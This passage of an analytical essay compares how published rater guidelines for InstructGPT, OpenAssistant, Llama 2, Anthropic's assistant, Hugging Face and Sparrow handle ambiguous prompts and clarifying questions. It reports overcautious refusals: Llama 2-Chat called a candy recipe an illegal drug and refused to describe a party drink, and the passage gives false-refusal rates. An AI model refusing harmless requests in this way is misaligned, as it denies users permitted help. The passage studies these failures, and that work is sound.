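So the data probably has few prompts that nobody can understand and a fair number that can be read in two ways. The number of ambiguous prompts is unknown because OpenAssistant had no equivalent of the "Ambiguous" label that OpenAI's raters applied to about 8% of reward model prompts.

### What a ranker could reward

Ranking determines much of what a model learns, but LAION's ranking rules don't mention clarifying questions. Under these rules, volunteers rank replies by how well they follow the guidelines, with factual accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost". Rankers can give credit for a clarifying question because the guidelines require writers to ask when a request is unclear, but they have to remember that rule from the writing task.

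The instructions for the ranking task itself favor answering over asking. LAION's *Ranking assistant replies* mainly requires a reply to "fulfill the request given by the previous prompt" and contain no inaccuracies. A clarifying question can be accurate, but it doesn't fulfill the request yet. As in other comparisons, the ranker doesn't see the exchange that a question would lead to, even though the conversation tree may later include one.

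The planning slides illustrate ranking with an unclear request. A user who is learning chess asks "What's the best move?" and the three replies to rank are "What is the game state?", "e4" (a common opening move) and one that begins "It depends". LAION gives no correct order. The question should come first under the rules for writing replies, because e4 is a fine answer at the start of a game but useless in the middle of one. But e4 could arguably come first under the ranking instructions, since it is the only reply that certainly gives an answer.

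One ranking rule nearly covers the case. Volunteers should rank a reply that admits not knowing the answer below a correct reply and above an incorrect one. A clarifying question isn't quite an admission of ignorance (the assistant may know both dates), but a ranker looking for guidance could easily treat it as one. However, whether a direct answer to an ambiguous request is correct depends on who is reading it.

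In the MasterChef Junior example, 60% of rankers again have the American series in mind and 40% the British one. They compare a reply that gives the American date with one that asks a clarifying question. Kilcher and colleagues required three rankings per set and merged them using ranked pairs, a voting method that amounts to a majority vote when there are only two replies. The table compares three ways rankers might treat the clarifying question.

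| Treatment of the question | Rankers with the American reading prefer | Rankers with the British reading prefer | Date wins a single ranking | Date wins the merged ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, because it doesn't fulfill the request | the date | either, at random | 80% | 90% |
| Same as admitting ignorance | the date | the question | 60% | 65% |
| Credit for following the rule on alternative interpretations | the question | the question | 0% | 0% |

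The same published guidelines can therefore produce data that strongly favors guessing or data that always favors asking, depending on which passage the rankers have in mind. Merging is a sensible way to reduce noise, but in the first two cases it makes matters worse by turning a majority reading into something closer to a unanimous one.

A reply with a stated assumption may rank higher than a question. Rankers should penalize replies that lack "adequate warnings or caveats", and "assuming you mean the American series" is a caveat. They should also penalize superfluous details, but a single clause hardly counts as superfluous.

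### Who had a reason to ask

OpenAssistant was in one respect better placed than InstructGPT to reward clarifying questions, because Kilcher and colleagues trained their reward models on rankings of replies written by people rather than models. People can ask such questions even when a model would not.

But a comparison between asking and guessing needs one reply that asks and one that answers, and the published settings allowed at most two replies per message. If a fraction f of writers ask and the rest answer, the chance of getting one of each is 2f(1 − f), which is 18% if one writer in ten asks and 50% if half do. If every writer follows the rule, the chance is zero, and the model would get plenty of demonstrations of asking but no comparison in which asking is ranked above guessing.

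Writers also had reasons not to ask. They earned points for a public leaderboard, and many of those points depended on how highly other volunteers ranked their replies, so a writer who expected rankers to dislike questions had a motive to guess. The reply form also had a progress bar to encourage longer messages, and a short question such as "Which country do you mean?" would fill little of it. Writers saw this bar before anyone ranked their replies, although LAION told rankers not to judge replies by length.

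Labels raise a similar problem. Volunteers who rated individual replies were not supposed to rate one if they were unsure whether it satisfied the user's request. A conscientious volunteer who sees two readings of a prompt can't be sure and should skip the reply, so volunteers who notice ambiguity are less likely to leave a rating than those who see only one reading.

Rankings also affected the choice of demonstrations. Kilcher and colleagues trained one of their models only on the top-ranked conversation threads, so if a clarifying question ranked below a guess, that model's training data included neither the question nor the exchange that followed.

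### The examples and the two copies of the text

LAION's guidelines link to a page of sample conversations, *Examples*, where a volunteer might look to find out what "unclear" means. The assistant asks for a rephrasing in only one of them, under the heading "Dealing with inappropriate prompts", in reply to a string of random letters and digits. It apologizes and says it isn't sure what the user is trying to say. No sample shows a request with two plausible readings, so a volunteer who learned from the examples alone would learn a threshold much like "too confusing", and would ask a generic question where OpenAI wanted an explanation of the confusion.

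Another pair of LAION's samples deals with an unstated purpose. In one, a user asks which European countries offer assisted suicide, and the assistant lists them. In the other, the user asks the same question after speaking of feeling worthless, and the assistant responds with concern that they may want to harm themselves. It infers the purpose from the conversation rather than asking why they want to know, then offers a crisis line number if the user says which country they live in. Guessing the purpose is reasonable here because overlooking a suicide risk is more dangerous than showing unneeded concern.

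The rules on unclear requests have the same wording on the website and in the paper's appendix. Kilcher and colleagues describe the appendix as a full copy of the guidelines "at the present time", so volunteers who joined in the first weeks may have worked from an earlier version.

It is less certain how many volunteers read the full text. The short page for each task ends with a reminder to read it, but the ranking page doesn't mention clarification. In a survey with 270 responses, 81% agreed that the website made it clear what to do, and 59% felt they could always ask the community or the moderators for help. Kilcher and colleagues recruited the respondents through the project's chat server, so both figures are probably too high.

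### No count of clarifying questions

Neither the paper nor the dataset's documentation gives a count of clarifying questions. Volunteers labeled messages for spam, quality, humor, creativity and several other properties, but not for whether a reply asked the user a question. Every message is public, so anyone could count the questions, although a search for question marks would also find offers of further help and rhetorical questions. A useful count would cover only replies to ambiguous prompts, so someone would have to identify those prompts first.

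Kilcher and colleagues say that models trained on the data were highly consistent with the guidelines. They give no figures and don't break the result down by rule, so the models could have followed the rules on politeness and formatting but not those on clarification. The only related measurement is indirect. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, found that preference training on a mix of datasets that included OpenAssistant made models less likely to ask questions or acknowledge what the user had said. Because the datasets were mixed, the effect of OpenAssistant's own rankings can't be separated out.

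## Llama 2 and Hugging Face, 2023: the rater judges as the user

When Meta built Llama 2-Chat in 2023, the person who chose between two answers had also written the prompt. These raters knew what they had meant, whereas an OpenAssistant volunteer answering an unclear request can't find out what its writer meant. Meta therefore had less need of a rule about inferring intent. It published only a summary of its guidelines, so the full version may have included one.

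### The published summary

In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report that raters wrote 27,540 demonstrations, supplying both the prompt and the answer, and made more than a million comparisons.

Demonstrations had to be "informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless", with harmlessness taking priority in case of conflict. Reviewers then approved an answer only if it fitted the conversation so far, followed the instructions in the prompt, had no writing errors and avoided four kinds of harmful content. This part of the paper doesn't mention unclear requests. Requiring relevance might rule out an answer to the wrong reading, and requiring truthfulness might rule out an invented detail, but neither requirement settles whether a writer should guess or ask. A clarifying question could even fail the review, because it doesn't yet follow the instructions in the prompt. It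 would also be odd for writers to ask one, since they wrote the prompts themselves.

The Llama 2 paper does not reproduce the criteria Meta gave raters for comparing responses, but it defines helpfulness as how well responses "fulfill users' requests and provide requested information". Taken literally, this definition favors an answer over a clarifying question, as do LAION's ranking instructions.

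The safety guidelines come a little closer to addressing unclear requests. They list the steps of a good response to a risky prompt in order: deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, then add information if possible. The steps don't include asking a question, although some risky prompts plainly lack details. Meta's sample prompts from its safety evaluation include "how can I find out if i have cancer?" and a question from someone with $20,000 of credit card debt who wants a new car. Good answers depend on the person's symptoms or income, and the stakes are high, so a value-of-information calculation would often favor asking. Llama 2-Chat broke the safety rules most often on advice of this kind, and Touvron and colleagues name only one cause, a missing disclaimer such as "I am not a professional".

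The only line specifically about confused questions is an instruction to the model. When Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with its competitors, it gave most of the models a system prompt, standing instructions that a model reads before the conversation. If a question "does not make any sense, or is not factually coherent", the model should explain why instead of answering incorrectly. That covers nonsense and false premises but not a sensible question with two possible meanings. The raters in this comparison had to choose the better response, meaning the one that was "helpful while also being safe and honest".

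Applicants for the rating work may have learned more from the entrance tests. One test had 31 questions, and applicants passed if they agreed with the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26. If any of those questions involved an unclear prompt, the team's preference counted as the correct answer.

### What authorship does and doesn't fix

An InstructGPT rater could misread a customer's prompt and then reward a model for making the same mistake. This can't easily happen when raters write the prompts themselves. A British rater who asks the MasterChef Junior question and gets the American date has reason to mark the answer wrong.

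Raters who write the prompt themselves know what they meant, but that doesn't help them judge how much a clarifying question is worth. In the earlier example in which nobody gave a clarifying question any credit, the American date would still win 80% of comparisons if the raters wrote the prompt.

The mix of readings also still comes from the raters, not from the assistant's eventual users. If every rater is American, everyone who types the question means the American series, and a silent guess is always right. Anthropic had used the same design a year earlier. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes raters who held their own conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. About 80% of the data came from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.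 The researchers recruited these workers in the United States because a trial with an international group had produced worse data. When they wrote "the president", they presumably meant the American one. OpenAI warned its raters against assuming this, but here the assumption would nearly always have been correct, and no rater would have had reason to object.

When raters judge conversations they wrote themselves, it is also hard for anyone else to check their judgment. Bai and colleagues had workers review each other's conversations, and found that agreement between the writer and the reviewer was a poor guide to quality. Workers who often chose difficult topics tended to get low scores. The researchers agreed with their workers on only about 63% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Some of that disagreement may come from reviewers not knowing what the writer had wanted, but we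 can't tell from the figure how much is due to this rather than to differences in taste or care.

In Meta's final evaluation, three raters judged each pair of responses, so at least two of them lacked the benefit of having written the prompt. Their agreement on helpfulness, corrected for chance, was between 0.37 and 0.55, where 1 is the maximum. It was lowest when the two models were about equally good, which suggests that close contests explain much of the disagreement. These raters also judged only the last response in a conversation. Touvron and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest rating the whole experience of completing a task, which would let raters consider whether a clarifying question helped.

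### Prompts composed for the task

People paid to write prompts may write clearer ones than people who want something from the assistant. Meta asked its raters to start with relatively simple prompts and move on to complex ones as the model improved. Applicants for the job also had to pass a timed test of grammar, reading and writing style. Anthropic sent its regular workers a list of ideas that included requests that leave almost nothing open to interpretation, such as asking for a summary "with exactly two bullet points" or having the model put a text into capital letters.

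The InstructGPT labels also support this, since they imply that customers' prompts were ambiguous more often than rater-written ones. But neither Meta nor Anthropic measured how ambiguous the prompts it collected were. The prompts were also short, averaging 31 tokens in Meta's data and 18 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, according to Touvron and colleagues. A short request can leave out a lot, and the writer may not notice because they already know the missing part.

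Missing details are a bigger problem. A rater who types "Book a flight to London" to fill a quota isn't going to London and has no budget or preferred departure time. A response that silently assumes both can't be wrong for the rater, though a real traveler would lose money on the wrong ticket. If the model asks, the rater has to make up an answer, which is extra work with no benefit. The argument that authors know what they meant therefore holds for ambiguous wording, where the author had one sense in mind, but much less for details or purposes that never existed.

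Some raters brought real needs. Anthropic's instructions allow for workers who tell the model about a difficult personal situation, and workers could ask for help with any text-only task. Their judgments on requests that came from real needs are probably the best evidence these projects collected of what users want.

### A question as an attempt to help

Anthropic instructs these workers to consider, in each comparison, whether a response was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help directly, or "to elicit information that will make it easier for the AI to help" later in the conversation. A rater who follows this gives a clarifying question credit for the answer it leads to, before seeing that answer. Neither OpenAI's clause about confusing instructions nor LAION's rule about alternative interpretations tells raters to consider later turns.

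The instructions use an example to limit the credit. A user with a cat has just got a dog and wants to know how to introduce them. One possible reply calls the pets cute and asks for a more detailed description. Anthropic faults this reply as friendly but indirect, because the assistant doesn't need the description "to begin to help". It adds that the assistant should ask for more information only if it is relevant. Someone with a practical request usually wants a concise response.

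These are two different tests. A question about the dog's age or whether the cat has met dogs before would be relevant, but the assistant could start helping without asking it. Under the stricter test, the assistant should give general advice first and perhaps ask afterward, while under the looser one it could open with the question. The sentence about eliciting information supports the looser test, since it requires only that the information make helping easier.

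In a second example, a user asks what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost, and the assistant guesses $317 "if you're flying on October 8th". Workers should never reward this, because the assistant can't know the fare, today's date or when the user plans to fly. The reply states the date it assumes, so stating an assumption doesn't excuse made-up facts. In the better reply, the assistant admits that it has no current information and gives a rough figure of a few hundred dollars. No sample reply asks for the travel date, and rightly so, because an assistant that couldn't look up fares couldn't have used it.

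It is uncertain how much these rules mattered. The paper prints excerpts of them from a separate page that workers reached through a link, and Bai and colleagues say they largely let workers decide what "helpful" meant. Mechanical Turk workers were also paid by the task, which encouraged quick conversations, and a clarifying question makes a conversation longer. On the other hand, workers continued each conversation from the reply they had chosen, so one who picked a question then answered it and saw what came next. After hundreds of conversations, that worker would have had a good idea of whether questions were worth the trouble. Late in the project, some workers could also rewrite a reply and have the new version count as the winner, so they could in principle reward a clarifying question that no model had produced. These rewrites made up less than 10% of the data from that phase.

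Meta trained its reward models partly on public preference datasets, including Anthropic's, so Anthropic's instructions may have had a small influence on Llama 2-Chat as well.

### Recording how much better an answer is

Besides choosing an answer, Meta's raters recorded how strongly they preferred it, on four grades that ran from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/ unsure". Touvron and colleagues used the grades to add a margin m to the standard pairwise loss:

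loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

If the chosen answer leads by 2, the loss is 1.31 with a margin of 3 and 0.13 without a margin. With the margin, training therefore keeps pushing the two scores apart. Touvron and colleagues tried a small and a large set of margins. Accuracy in the table is the share of test comparisons in which the helpfulness reward model agreed with the rater.

| Grade | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy with no margin | Accuracy of the final model |
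|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 54.7% |

Margins can help a clarifying question, but less than one might expect. Suppose that raters credit the question with the answer it leads to, and that the 40% who mean the British series call it significantly better than the American date. When two responses have equal scores, each comparison pushes them apart with a strength of σ(m). Under the large margins, this strength is 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.73 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for the lowest grade, "negligibly better". The 40% favor the question with a combined strength of 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. If the other 60% call the date slightly better, their combined strength is 0.6 × 0.73 = 0.44, and the date still scores higher.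 Its final lead is 0.40, compared with 0.41 without margins. If they call the date only negligibly better, their combined strength drops to 0.30 and the question scores higher.

Each pair's pull has a maximum strength of 1, so a disastrous guess counts at most twice as much as a trivial inconvenience. The grades change the outcome only when the majority barely minds being asked to clarify.

The grades describe how far apart two answers are, so the 54.7% in the bottom row doesn't measure how often requests were unclear. Two nearly identical answers to a clear question belong in the lowest grade, while an unclear prompt can produce a "significantly better" if only one response matches what the rater who wrote it had in mind. The lowest grade also combines raters who saw a tiny difference with raters who couldn't decide. Since they had written the prompt, their doubt was probably about the answers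 and not about its meaning. The lowest grade's share grew sharply during the project, which Touvron and colleagues attribute to better models that gave raters two good answers to choose from. To measure the effect of unclear prompts, Meta would have needed a label for the prompt, like the one OpenAI's raters applied.

Anthropic also asked workers how strong each preference was but discarded the weakest grade. If a worker found a guess and a clarifying question about equally helpful and clicked near the middle, as instructed, that comparison could be left out of the reward model's training data.

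### Innocent requests with alarming words

The clearest examples of Llama 2-Chat misunderstanding users are in the safety part of the paper. When asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of candy, it called this a dangerous and illegal drug and encouraged the user to seek help for addiction. It also refused to explain how to make "a bomb drink" for a party, saying that would be illegal and potentially dangerous.

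Another example shows six versions of the model, trained with different amounts of safety data, answering the question "What does sex in a pan taste like?" Sex in a pan is a dessert. The version with no safety data described a spicy and sour Thai dish, and the one with 10% of the data described a sexual activity. The version with all the safety data warned against sexual activities with a pan. None described the dessert correctly, and none asked what the user meant. The reward model for helpfulness gave all six low scores, from 0.18 down to 0.07. The safety reward model's score rose from 0.53 to 0.92. During reinforcement learning, Meta used only the safety score for prompts it had tagged as potentially unsafe, so a refusal based on a misreading could earn a high reward.

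The way Meta collected its safety data probably contributed. Raters wrote prompts they thought would provoke an unsafe response, with techniques such as metaphor and misspelling, and then chose the safest answer. When a prompt contained a word with both a harmful and a harmless sense, the rater would usually have meant the harmful one. Raters knew what they meant, so they could reliably reward responses based on that reading, and the data included few cases in which the harmless reading was correct.

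Meta also gave the model written instructions for responding to risky prompts, then trained it to produce the resulting answers without the instructions. One instruction resolves doubt against the user: when in doubt, it is better to "point out what is problematic with the human's question" than to answer "I don't know". Touvron and colleagues found that the technique caused more false refusals on harmless prompts, and restricted it to risky ones.

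To measure false refusals, Meta assembled 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous. As Meta added safety data, the refusal rate on this set rose from 15% (about 32 prompts) to 27% (about 57). On ordinary helpfulness prompts, it never exceeded 0.05%. The borderline prompts are difficult by design, so the higher figures don't describe normal use. They also cover only refusals, so an answer like the one about the Thai dish wouldn't be counted. Most people who know the candy or the dessert would find nothing unclear in these requests. The failures are relevant here because a single question ("Do you mean the candy?") would have prevented them, and no published rule tells Meta's raters to give credit for asking it.

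### Judging as the user of someone else's prompt

Hugging Face also told its raters to judge as users, but it supplied the prompts. In its instructions of June 8, 2023, Lambert asks raters to read a prompt and two responses, then move a slider from 1 to 8 toward the more helpful one. The more helpful response is the one "you personally find more useful", and raters should consider which response they would prefer to get from the chatbot.

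This standard makes sense for Meta's and Anthropic's raters because they had asked the question themselves, but Hugging Face's raters were judging answers to someone else's question. A rater who thinks of the American series will find the American date useful, whatever the person who wrote the prompt wanted to know. OpenAI had also asked raters which output they would rather receive, but as a guide for borderline cases, alongside the rule about answering the question that users "meant to ask". Lambert's version, partly derived from OpenAI's, keeps the personal preference but drops that rule. It also doesn't mention asking for clarification, assuming extra context or being sensitive to other countries.

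A personal standard also leaves plenty of room for taste. Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?* says chat models are difficult to evaluate because much of what users prefer is a matter of style. When a rater doesn't notice that a prompt is unclear, and two responses both guess confidently at its meaning, style may be the only difference left to judge.

The instructions tell raters who don't know a topic, such as the characters in a request for a Harry Potter dialogue, to do some light research or skip the task. Research could reveal that a show has two national versions, but a rater who already knows one of them would see no reason to look.

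Lambert lists two faults that can make a response unhelpful, and a hurried rater could see either in a clarifying question. In the first, the response "does not actually answer the instruction" and merely says that it can do what the user wants. "Happy to book that. What's your budget?" nearly fits this description. In the second, the response turns into a conversation between an AI and a human when the prompt didn't request one. This was probably aimed at models that wrote the user's next message themselves, a common fault at the time, but a clarifying question also turns a single request into a conversation.

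## The four sets of guidelines applied to one ambiguous prompt

In 2022, DeepMind published a rule that gives credit for asking a clarifying question. It was among the rules for Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions and can show evidence from a web search. Neither Meta nor Hugging Face published such a rule. This section applies the Sparrow rules and the guidelines for InstructGPT, OpenAssistant and Llama 2 to the same unclear prompt.

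### Sparrow's rules on asking and assuming

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, list 23 rules for the chatbot Sparrow. One requires its statements to stay on topic, by giving relevant information or "asking clarifying questions if the user is unclear". Another says "Do not make assumptions about the user, only draw conclusions supported by the dialogue." A third requires Sparrow to address the user's queries clearly. The researchers kept each rule short so that raters could understand it without reading the others. Such short rules leave no room to explain what "unclear" means or which rule takes priority when two conflict.

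Raters applied the rules through adversarial probing. Each rater saw one rule, tried to lead Sparrow into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. They found violations in 25% of ratings for both the rule on assumptions (1,260 ratings) and the rule on staying on topic (850 ratings). These ratings cover many versions of the model under deliberate pressure, so they don't describe ordinary use. The topic rule also covers irrelevant answers, so we can't tell how often Sparrow broke it by failing to ask a clarifying question.

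In a separate task, raters chose the best of several ways to continue a conversation in which a model had also written the user's messages. When one of those messages was unclear, nobody had meant anything by it, so the rater could only consider what a user might plausibly have wanted.

Training combined the two kinds of judgment. In simplified form:

reward = preference score + average of the rule scores − penalties for length and bad formatting

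The researchers rescaled the scores to comparable ranges before adding them. If the average covers all 23 rules, a response that does three standard deviations worse on one rule loses 3/23, or 0.13, which a lead of 0.13 standard deviations in the preference score offsets. A guess that breaks the rule on assumptions can therefore score higher than a clarifying question even if raters only slightly prefer it. The length penalty favors the question slightly, because questions are usually short.

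A social-bias test of Sparrow gave a result consistent with this. The test includes questions that lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer is "unknown". Reinforcement learning lowered accuracy on these questions from 87% to 65%, because the model answered "unknown" less often. Its mistakes tended to reinforce stereotypes, even though a rule against stereotypes was part of its reward. Glaese and colleagues don't attribute the drop to the weighting of the rules, and the test measures whether the model abstains, not whether it asks for clarification.

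### The published clauses side by side

In the table, "stated" means the published text makes the point explicitly, "implied" means the point follows from another clause or an example, and "absent" means the text doesn't address it.

| | Infers intent | Penalizes guessing | Credits asking | Allows skipping | Threshold for asking | Who wrote the prompt | Full text public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
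| InstructGPT | Stated | Stated, for invented context | Stated | Stated, if the task is very unclear | Stated: "too confusing" | Stated: mostly customers, for comparisons | Stated in part: evaluation rules linked, training rules absent |
| Sparrow | Implied: conclusions the dialogue supports | Stated, for assumptions about the user | Stated | Absent for unclear prompts | Stated: "if the user is unclear" | Stated: a model, or the rater when probing | Stated in part: all rules, but only sample task screens |
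| OpenAssistant | Implied by an example | Stated | Stated for writers, implied for rankers | Stated, for rating a reply | Stated: the answer "could run counter to an alternative interpretation" | Stated: usually another volunteer | Stated in full |
| Llama 2 | Absent | Implied by "truthful" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated: the rater | Absent: summary only |

The table leaves out some differences in what raters could do about a prompt they didn't understand. DeepMind let raters skip tasks without penalty, but this was for their well-being. A Sparrow rater who didn't understand a conversation could mark every option as bad, and training then treated each option as having lost to an imaginary response of average quality. A clarifying question among those options would have lost along with the guesses. Meta's raters had to choose a winner even when unsure.

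Unlike the other guidelines, OpenAssistant's allow the person who answers a clarifying question to change the request instead of explaining it. Kilcher and colleagues mention "modifying the original intent" as something a volunteer playing the user may do.

### Four answers to one email

Suppose a user pastes in an email from a colleague who offers to meet on Tuesday or Thursday, and adds "Write a polite reply to this email." The request is easy to understand, but the assistant doesn't know which day suits the user, or whether either does. It could give any of these answers:

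- a reply that accepts Tuesday
- a reply that accepts, with a blank for the day
- a question about which day suits the user
- two replies, one for each day

The table ranks them from 1 (best) to 4 under the most natural reading of each document. A range means the published text doesn't settle the order. For Llama 2, the ranking assumes the rater had either Tuesday or no particular day in mind.

| Answer | InstructGPT | Sparrow | OpenAssistant | Llama 2 |
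|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts Tuesday | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Leaves a blank | 1 | 1–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Asks which day | 3 | 1–3 | 1 | 4 |
| Drafts both replies | 2 | 1–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 |

Three of the four documents put the silent guess last. They disagree mainly about the question.

**InstructGPT.** The clause against "extraneous extra context" matters most here. The email mentions Tuesday, but the claim that the user is free then is invented. OpenAI's example, a reply that claims the user is free next weekend, contains almost the same mistake. The draft with a blank and the pair of drafts both avoid it, and the warning against overly long answers slightly favors the blank. The clarifying question ranks third because the clause about clarification covers only confusing instructions, which this one isn't, and a usable draft does more to "help the user solve their task".

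The rater has some freedom in ordering the responses at the bottom of the list. The question should rank above the invented acceptance under the evaluation rules, which put truthfulness first, but the order could easily be reversed under the training rules, which put helpfulness first. The user will presumably read the draft before sending it and can change "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in a second, which is quicker than answering a question and waiting for the draft. A wrong guess does much less harm here than it would if the assistant sent the email itself.

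**Sparrow.** Accepting Tuesday breaks the rule against assumptions, since nothing in the conversation suggests the user is free that day. The other three answers probably break no rule. The question satisfies the topic rule if the rater considers the user unclear, although a strict rater might object that it doesn't yet address the query. Because a response either follows a rule or doesn't, raters can't use the rules to rank the three answers that pass. Their order comes from the separate preference task, in which raters chose whichever response they thought best.

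**OpenAssistant.** LAION's rule on alternative interpretations bars a reply that accepts Tuesday, because it would be wrong for a user who prefers Thursday. Read literally, the rule also bars the draft with a blank and the pair of drafts, since all of them accept the invitation and would be wrong for a user who wants to decline, so the only response it allows is the clarifying question.

The ranking depends on whether the volunteer considers the request unclear. A volunteer who doesn't can treat the question as evasive and rank it third, below the blank and the two drafts. Accepting Tuesday ranks last either way, because LAION also bans unfounded assumptions. The blank and the two drafts could go in either order. A strict volunteer could mark the blank down because the item that bans unfounded assumptions also bans incomplete information, but the two drafts include at least one that the user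 doesn't need. Kilcher and colleagues list conciseness among the aims of the guidelines, which slightly favors the blank.

**Llama 2.** The only relevant text Meta published is its definition of helpfulness as fulfilling the user's request. The rater wrote the prompt and probably made up the email too, so the ranking depends mostly on what they had in mind. If they were thinking of Tuesday, or no day at all, accepting Tuesday ranks first because it gives them a finished reply with nothing wrong in it, and the question ranks last because it gives them no reply yet. If they were thinking of Thursday, the blank and the two drafts rank highest, the question ranks third, and accepting Tuesday ranks last.

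In Meta's final evaluation, raters answered on a seven-point scale with "About the same" in the middle. A rater who thought the blank and the two drafts were equally good could record that, whereas the training comparisons forced raters to choose one.

### A misspelled day

The rules of InstructGPT and OpenAssistant differ more sharply when a prompt has one likely reading. Suppose the user adds "say yes to Thusday". They almost certainly mean Thursday, but the email also offers Tuesday, and "Thusday" could be a misspelling of that. The assistant can accept Thursday or ask which day they meant.

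OpenAI's clause on mis-asked questions clearly covers a misspelled day, so the reply that accepts Thursday ranks higher. Asking for clarification would look pedantic, and no clause supports it, because the instruction is hardly confusing.

Under LAION's rule, the misspelling makes the request unclear, and a reply that accepts Thursday is wrong for the rare user who meant Tuesday. The volunteer should therefore ask which day the user meant, unless they decide that the request is clear, as most volunteers probably would.

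The documents differ here because OpenAI's clause depends on the most likely meaning, while LAION's depends on whether another meaning exists. The most likely meaning was of little use for the original email because the user had given no hint about the day.

Sparrow's rule gives the same result as InstructGPT's because the conversation indicates that the user means Thursday. Llama 2 raters write their own prompts, so they know which day they meant.

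### What a change of wording could do in training

Suppose a developer shows raters two replies, one that accepts Tuesday and one that asks which day suits, under two versions of a guideline. To use hypothetical figures, 30% of raters prefer the question when the guideline stresses finishing the task, and 70% prefer it when the guideline stresses not guessing.

The best-fitting gap between the scores of the question and the guess is again the log odds of the raters' choices:

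ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85 in the first case, and ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ +0.85 in the second.

The size of the gap is the same and only its sign has changed, but the last step of training can turn this into a large difference in behavior. If β is the weight on that step's penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible model has

odds of asking = starting odds × e^(gap/β)

where the odds compare the question with the guess. Glaese and colleagues set their penalty weight to 0.2, which will do as an example, although their rewards were on a different scale. With β at 0.2, the factor e^(0.85/0.2) is about 69. Suppose that the starting model asks 10% of the time and guesses 90% of the time. With the positive gap, it ends up asking about 88% of the time. With the negative gap, it asks about 0.2% of the time, or once in 600 emails.

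A smaller shift in opinion has a smaller effect. If the shares were 45% and 55%, the gaps would be about −0.20 and +0.20, and the same model would ask 4% or 23% of the time. These figures describe an optimum that real training may not reach. They also consider only one prompt, whereas a real reward model learns from thousands and may score this question much like questions asked in response to other prompts. But they show why a modest majority among raters can produce an assistant that almost never asks.

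The rating form can change the gap even when raters' opinions stay the same. Suppose 20% of raters prefer the question, 40% prefer the guess and 40% call it a tie. OpenAI dropped ties, which leaves the question with a third of the remaining votes and a gap of ln(1/2), or −0.69. In the Sparrow collections that allowed ties, a tie trained the model to treat the options as equally likely to win. This effectively splits the tied votes evenly, so the question gets 40% and the gap shrinks to ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41.

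All of this assumes that a change of wording changes raters' judgments. Neither the 30% nor the 70% comes from an experiment with these guidelines. If raters mostly follow their own taste, the two versions would produce nearly the same gap.

### Different tasks and different amounts of detail

The comparison is partly unfair because the four documents served different purposes and their developers published different amounts of them. The difference in published detail matters most for Llama 2, where "absent" means only that Meta's summary lacks the point. It is not evidence that Meta cared less about guessing than LAION did.

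The "stated" cells are safer because unpublished pages can't remove a clause that OpenAI printed, although they could narrow it or add an exception. DeepMind's raters also learned from material outside the rules. They worked through 5 to 10 practice tasks and then saw the correct answers with an explanation, and the researchers kept data only from raters who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. If one of the practice tasks included a clarifying question, its explanation probably influenced raters' choices more than half a sentence in the topic rule did. The rankings above therefore show what a rater could justify from the published text, which may differ from what raters chose.

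LAION's rule on alternative interpretations is for volunteers writing answers, while OpenAI's published page is for raters judging finished ones. One project could sensibly use both, with writers who ask clarifying questions freely and raters who prefer a usable draft. Some of the contrast on the email may reflect this division of work rather than a disagreement about what a good assistant does.

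The email request suits three of the four sets of guidelines. OpenAI's instructions use a polite email reply as an example, OpenAssistant's volunteers could be asked for any kind of text, and Touvron and colleagues included writing and content creation among their evaluation prompt categories. The request fits Sparrow poorly because DeepMind designed that chatbot to provide information. Glaese and colleagues also say that they chose the rules to test a method, did not aim for completeness, and would expect to expand them substantially before real use.

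A factual question from their own paper makes a fairer test. A user asks "Is Ukraine safe to visit?" and Sparrow answers no, citing the US government's advice to US citizens. The user then asks about UK citizens, and Sparrow reports that Britain advises against travel there too. The researchers present the exchange as a good example, although the first answer relies on American advice for a user who hadn't given a nationality. (All of Sparrow's raters lived in the United Kingdom.)

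The documents again differ over the threshold for asking. OpenAI's clause on internationality counts against assuming the user is American, but the assistant doesn't need to ask because the question isn't confusing. Sparrow's rule on assumptions could count against the first answer, but a rater could accept it because it names the citizens it applies to. LAION's rule allows the answer because "no" was also correct for British travelers. If Britain had considered the country safe, the answer would have contradicted the British reading, and a volunteer would have had to ask. Meta's definition of helpfulness favors the direct answer as long as it is right for the rater who typed the question.

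## Studies of whether raters reward clarifying questions

Three things could explain why an assistant rarely asks users what they meant. The guidelines may have told raters to prefer an answer over a clarifying question. Raters may have seen only single replies, so they couldn't judge whether a question would lead to a better answer. Or people may dislike being asked questions, in which case the ratings reflected a real preference and training worked as intended.

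All three causes produce the same preference data, in which guesses rank above clarifying questions, so the rate at which models ask can't show which cause is responsible. To identify it, an experiment has to change one cause and hold the other two fixed, and few experiments do this.

### Preference training and the number of questions

In an early measurement from 2023, Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for charitable donations. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and wrote its own next message. GPT-4 then labeled the clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments such as "I see" in both the human and model messages. The model's messages contained 77.5% fewer of these than the human ones. Clarifying questions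 were rare in both, making up 3.8% of the human teachers' messages and 0.6% of the model's. In emotional support, the figures were 3.1% for the humans and zero for the model.

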